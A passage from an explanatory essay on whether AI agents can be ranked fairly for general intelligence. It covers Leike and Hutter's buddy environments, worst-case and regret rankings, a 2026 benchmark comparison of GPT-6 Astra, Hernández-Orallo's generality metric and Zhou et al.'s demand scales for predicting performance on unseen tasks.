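2. Construct a new environment that replays this history. For the first k − 1 steps it gives the same observations and rewards whatever the agent does, so P and Q reach step k with equal totals.
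3. At step k, the environment checks a single action. If the action is the one P would choose, the reward is 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise it is 0 forever.
4. P does better than Q in this environment, so Q does not dominate P after all.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" for P. Like the environment that punishes AIXI's first move, it is computable even if the agent is not. P's advantage equals the share of the discounting weight from step k onwards. If the first step carries half the weight, the second a quarter and so on, and the agents first differ at step 3, P's advantage is 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, which is 1/4.

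The theorem therefore implies that no test can rank any two agents fairly if a fair ranking must hold under every weighting and every computable environment might matter. This doesn't make all agents equally good. If P does better than Q in P's buddy environment but worse in nearly all others, most weightings would put Q well ahead.

### Smaller classes of tasks

A tester could avoid the theorem by considering fewer environments. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring environments to have a finite number of internal states isn't enough, because buddy environments meet this condition.

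One agent can dominate another when the class of environments is small enough, as in the game with two levers, where each lever always pays 1 or always pays 0. In all four versions of the game, an agent that stays with a lever after a reward and switches after getting nothing does at least as well as an agent that does the opposite, and it does better in two. Adding one more environment can end this dominance. If a lever stops paying after it pays once and the other lever pays next, the agent that switches after a reward earns 2 over two pulls, while the agent that stays earns 1.

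Whether one agent can dominate another therefore depends on whether the class includes tasks that reward what would normally be mistakes. Ordinary exams exclude these tasks. No arithmetic test gives credit for 7 × 8 = 54, so a pupil who gets every answer right dominates one who gets some wrong. Leaving such tasks out is reasonable, but it requires some knowledge of which tasks matter, and in the original question the tester has none.

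The proof relies on environments with irreversible mistakes, so one could also leave those out. Leike and Hutter mention a class of fully observable environments in which an agent can always get back to any situation. An ideal Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead as time goes on approaches the best possible performance in every environment of this class. But many agents may have this property, and it concerns only the long run. A finite test would have to separate them by how fast they learn, and which agent learns faster may depend on the environment.

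### Judging agents by their worst results

Ranking agents by their lowest score needs no weights. A's lowest score is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, so B ranks higher. This makes sense for an autopilot, where one serious failure can outweigh any number of good flights.

When the rule is applied to all computable environments, every agent ties. One of these environments gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst score is zero. A natural repair is to measure regret, the difference between what an agent earns and the most that any agent could have earned in the same environment. The environment with no reward then doesn't affect the ranking, because every agent has zero regret there.

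But agents also tie when they are compared by their worst-case regret. An environment could be a lock with a 100-digit code that gives no hints and allows only one attempt. The right code brings the full reward forever, and any other code brings nothing. For every agent, even one that guesses at random, there is some code that it has at most one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of entering. If that code is the right one, the agent's regret is almost the maximum, and longer codes can bring it arbitrarily close.

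With a short list of tasks, the rule gives a definite ranking, but a single task can decide it. If A scored 0.6 and B scored 0.1 in a fourth family, B's lowest score would drop to 0.1 and A would rank higher, although their other three scores hadn't changed. The lowest score may also reflect the task more than the agent, since one family may be harder than the rest.

A milder version takes the worst case over a range of acceptable weightings. If everyone agrees that each of the three original families deserves a weight of at least 0.2, A's total can fall to 0.40 but B's can't fall below 0.50, so a cautious buyer has good reason to prefer B. This is probably the most useful form of the rule, but people first have to agree on the minimum weights.

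### Many tests instead of one score

A tester can also publish all three scores for A and B without ranking the agents, and leave the weighting to whoever later finds out what the work involves. If the work turns out to be 80% mathematics and 10% each of the other two, that person can calculate that A would score 0.79 and B 0.45.

People often want a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities to get one AGI score, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. A single scale is convenient for tracking progress, but it can't show where two models' strengths differ.

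The AGI Society took the opposite approach in September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived" with GPT-6 Astra. Huang, like Brockman, named no test, so the society compared Astra with a long list of tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed. These are some of the scores it gives:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% |
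| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

Someone who regards advanced mathematics as the mark of general intelligence could see near-perfect success in the first row, while someone who cares most about AutomationBench would see a model that fails more often than it succeeds. If an AGI had to score at least 50% on every test in the table, Astra would fail only because the table includes AutomationBench.

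Other tests on the society's list are inconclusive. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Astra couldn't attempt without a robot. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Their rule gives all ten tasks equal weight, and its result depends on which tasks they chose.

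The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

The society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single one. The table supports both claims, but it doesn't show that Astra is twice as good at mathematics as at automation. Test designers choose how hard their questions are, and often make them hard enough that current models will fail many of them, so a score of 41.4% could be due to a weak model or a hard test.

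*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it to the taker in advance, and argues that this measures generality better than a fixed set of questions. Secret tasks, like the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, make it harder for developers to prepare. But the tasks depend on what the judge finds interesting, so a different judge might rank the same agents differently.

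### Generality as success up to a level of difficulty

Scores from different tests would be easier to compare if testers took difficulty into account. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses difficulty to separate how much an agent can do from how general it is.

In one example, two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, an average of 0.625. The questions belong to six tasks. The first agent answers at least one question correctly in every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. The variance of its scores across tasks is 0.016, compared with 0.203 for the second.

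Sorting the questions by difficulty suggests the opposite. The second agent does consistently well on easy questions, and its success falls sharply as they get harder. The first is equally unreliable at every level and gets every question on one topic wrong, even the easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that variance is a poor guide to generality. Hernández-Orallo had earlier given the simpler reason that an agent scoring 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one scoring 3, 3, 2 and 3, although their results have the same pattern.

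Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. The new measures are

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √( 2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

generality: 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, and it grows as the successes move towards harder tasks while easier ones remain unsolved. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1. These three agents face difficulties from 0 to 10, evenly distributed, and each solves half of all tasks:

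| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to level 5, none above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| None up to level 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

Two perfectly general agents can also be ranked without weighting the tasks. The more capable one solves every task that the other solves, so it does at least as well under any weighting.

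Real agents are not perfectly general, but the measure can still identify narrow ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied it to the results of 48 people and 12 programs on letter series from the C-test. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability because they solved some difficult series. But they failed on simple series that followed other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people, which an average score would not show.

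In a comparison of people with Q-learning programs, the two groups had similar capability but the programs were more general, so the generality measure doesn't always favour people. Low generality doesn't always mean specialisation either. An agent that fails at random half the time in every subject gets the same result as one that knows half the subjects perfectly. A tester would have to repeat similar questions to tell them apart.

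The bigger problem is that someone has to define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify iris species from petal and sepal size, using two definitions of a flower's difficulty. The first was the number of its ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species. The second was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify it. The most capable program was a neural network by the first definition and a simple linear method by the second. More capable programs tended to be less general by the first definition (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general by the second (0.11).

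A fair test is harder to design when the test takers are of different kinds. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is very hard for a person without paper and trivial for a pocket-sized computer, while recognising a friend's face was for a long time easy for people and hard for computers. If difficulty is measured by what is hard for people, an old computer seems to solve hard problems and fail easy ones, and so has low generality. If it is measured by what is hard for computers, people look erratic instead.

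The spacing of the difficulty scale affects the score because capability is measured as the area under a curve of success against difficulty. If the distance between two levels doubles, success between them counts twice as much. Choosing a scale therefore partly means choosing weights, though the choice is less arbitrary when the scale comes from something measurable, such as how many items the test taker has to remember.

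### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Since test takers differ in what they find hard, a single difficulty number may be too crude. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for every level.

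The scale for length accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to make the questions longer. If a question contains ten easy additions and is marked correct only if all ten are right, someone who gets 95% of additions right will pass about 60% of the time. The question is harder, but it doesn't require more mathematical ability. A separate figure gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

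Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on common ratings. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided that the question makes no higher demand on any other scale. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the tester repeated all the level-5 questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

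This protects the result against a change in the mix of levels, but not against every change in the tasks. If a model knows much more chemistry than biology, replacing level-5 chemistry questions with level-5 biology questions could lower its measured ability in natural science, even though the mix of levels stays the same.

The scales also show which abilities existing tests require. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of levels. A study of the scales appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes from it that the two sides in the long dispute over whether AI can reason had relied on tests that required very different levels of the same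 abilities.

Someone who doesn't yet know the tasks mainly needs the ratings to predict success. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model would probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 models to make such judgements from the ratings. They compared these predictors with a fine-tuned language model and a simpler method based on word vectors, both of which used the text of the question.

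The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Held back from training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

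On familiar kinds of question, the ratings matched the fine-tuned model in this comparison and beat the word vectors, and they gave more accurate chances of success than either. On unfamiliar kinds, the ratings did better than both. On new benchmarks, their predicted chances of success were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The word-vector method did slightly worse than guessing there, presumably because it had learned the wording of particular benchmarks.

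This is progress towards fairness in the sense of prediction. A tester can measure an agent now and decide what matters once a task turns up. The tester then needs only the task's ratings to predict how well the agent will do, without first running the agent on it. The ratings also allow a limited form of dominance. If one model is at least as able as another on every scale, we can expect it to do at least as well on any task whose demands the scales capture.

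But the prediction was weakest for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models. The figure for o1 on new benchmarks was only 0.71, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models, for which prediction would be most useful, are much stronger than o1, so the problem will have grown. The paper proposes a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10, which would extend the scales without changing the old ratings.

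The new benchmarks were also not very different from the old ones. All 20 consisted of text questions that AI researchers had written or collected, mostly for recent conferences. A predictor that works on an unfamiliar benchmark of this kind may not work on tasks in a factory or a negotiation.

*Scales++* (2025) uses the scales to choose small sets of questions that can stand in for much larger tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to what they tend to do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies it to jobs, and lets strengths in some abilities offset weaknesses in others. The paper notes that its profiles describe the base model, while an employer uses a model together with other software. A program that tracks objects out of view, for example, can supply an ability the model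 lacks.

A list of scales can also leave out something that a new task requires. Suppose an assistant has to answer a question by remembering what a customer said a month ago. The question may be short, familiar and easy to understand, so it would get low ratings on all 18 scales, and the predictor would predict success. But a model with no long-term memory would fail. The testers would learn which scale to add only after the task had turned up and the model had failed it.
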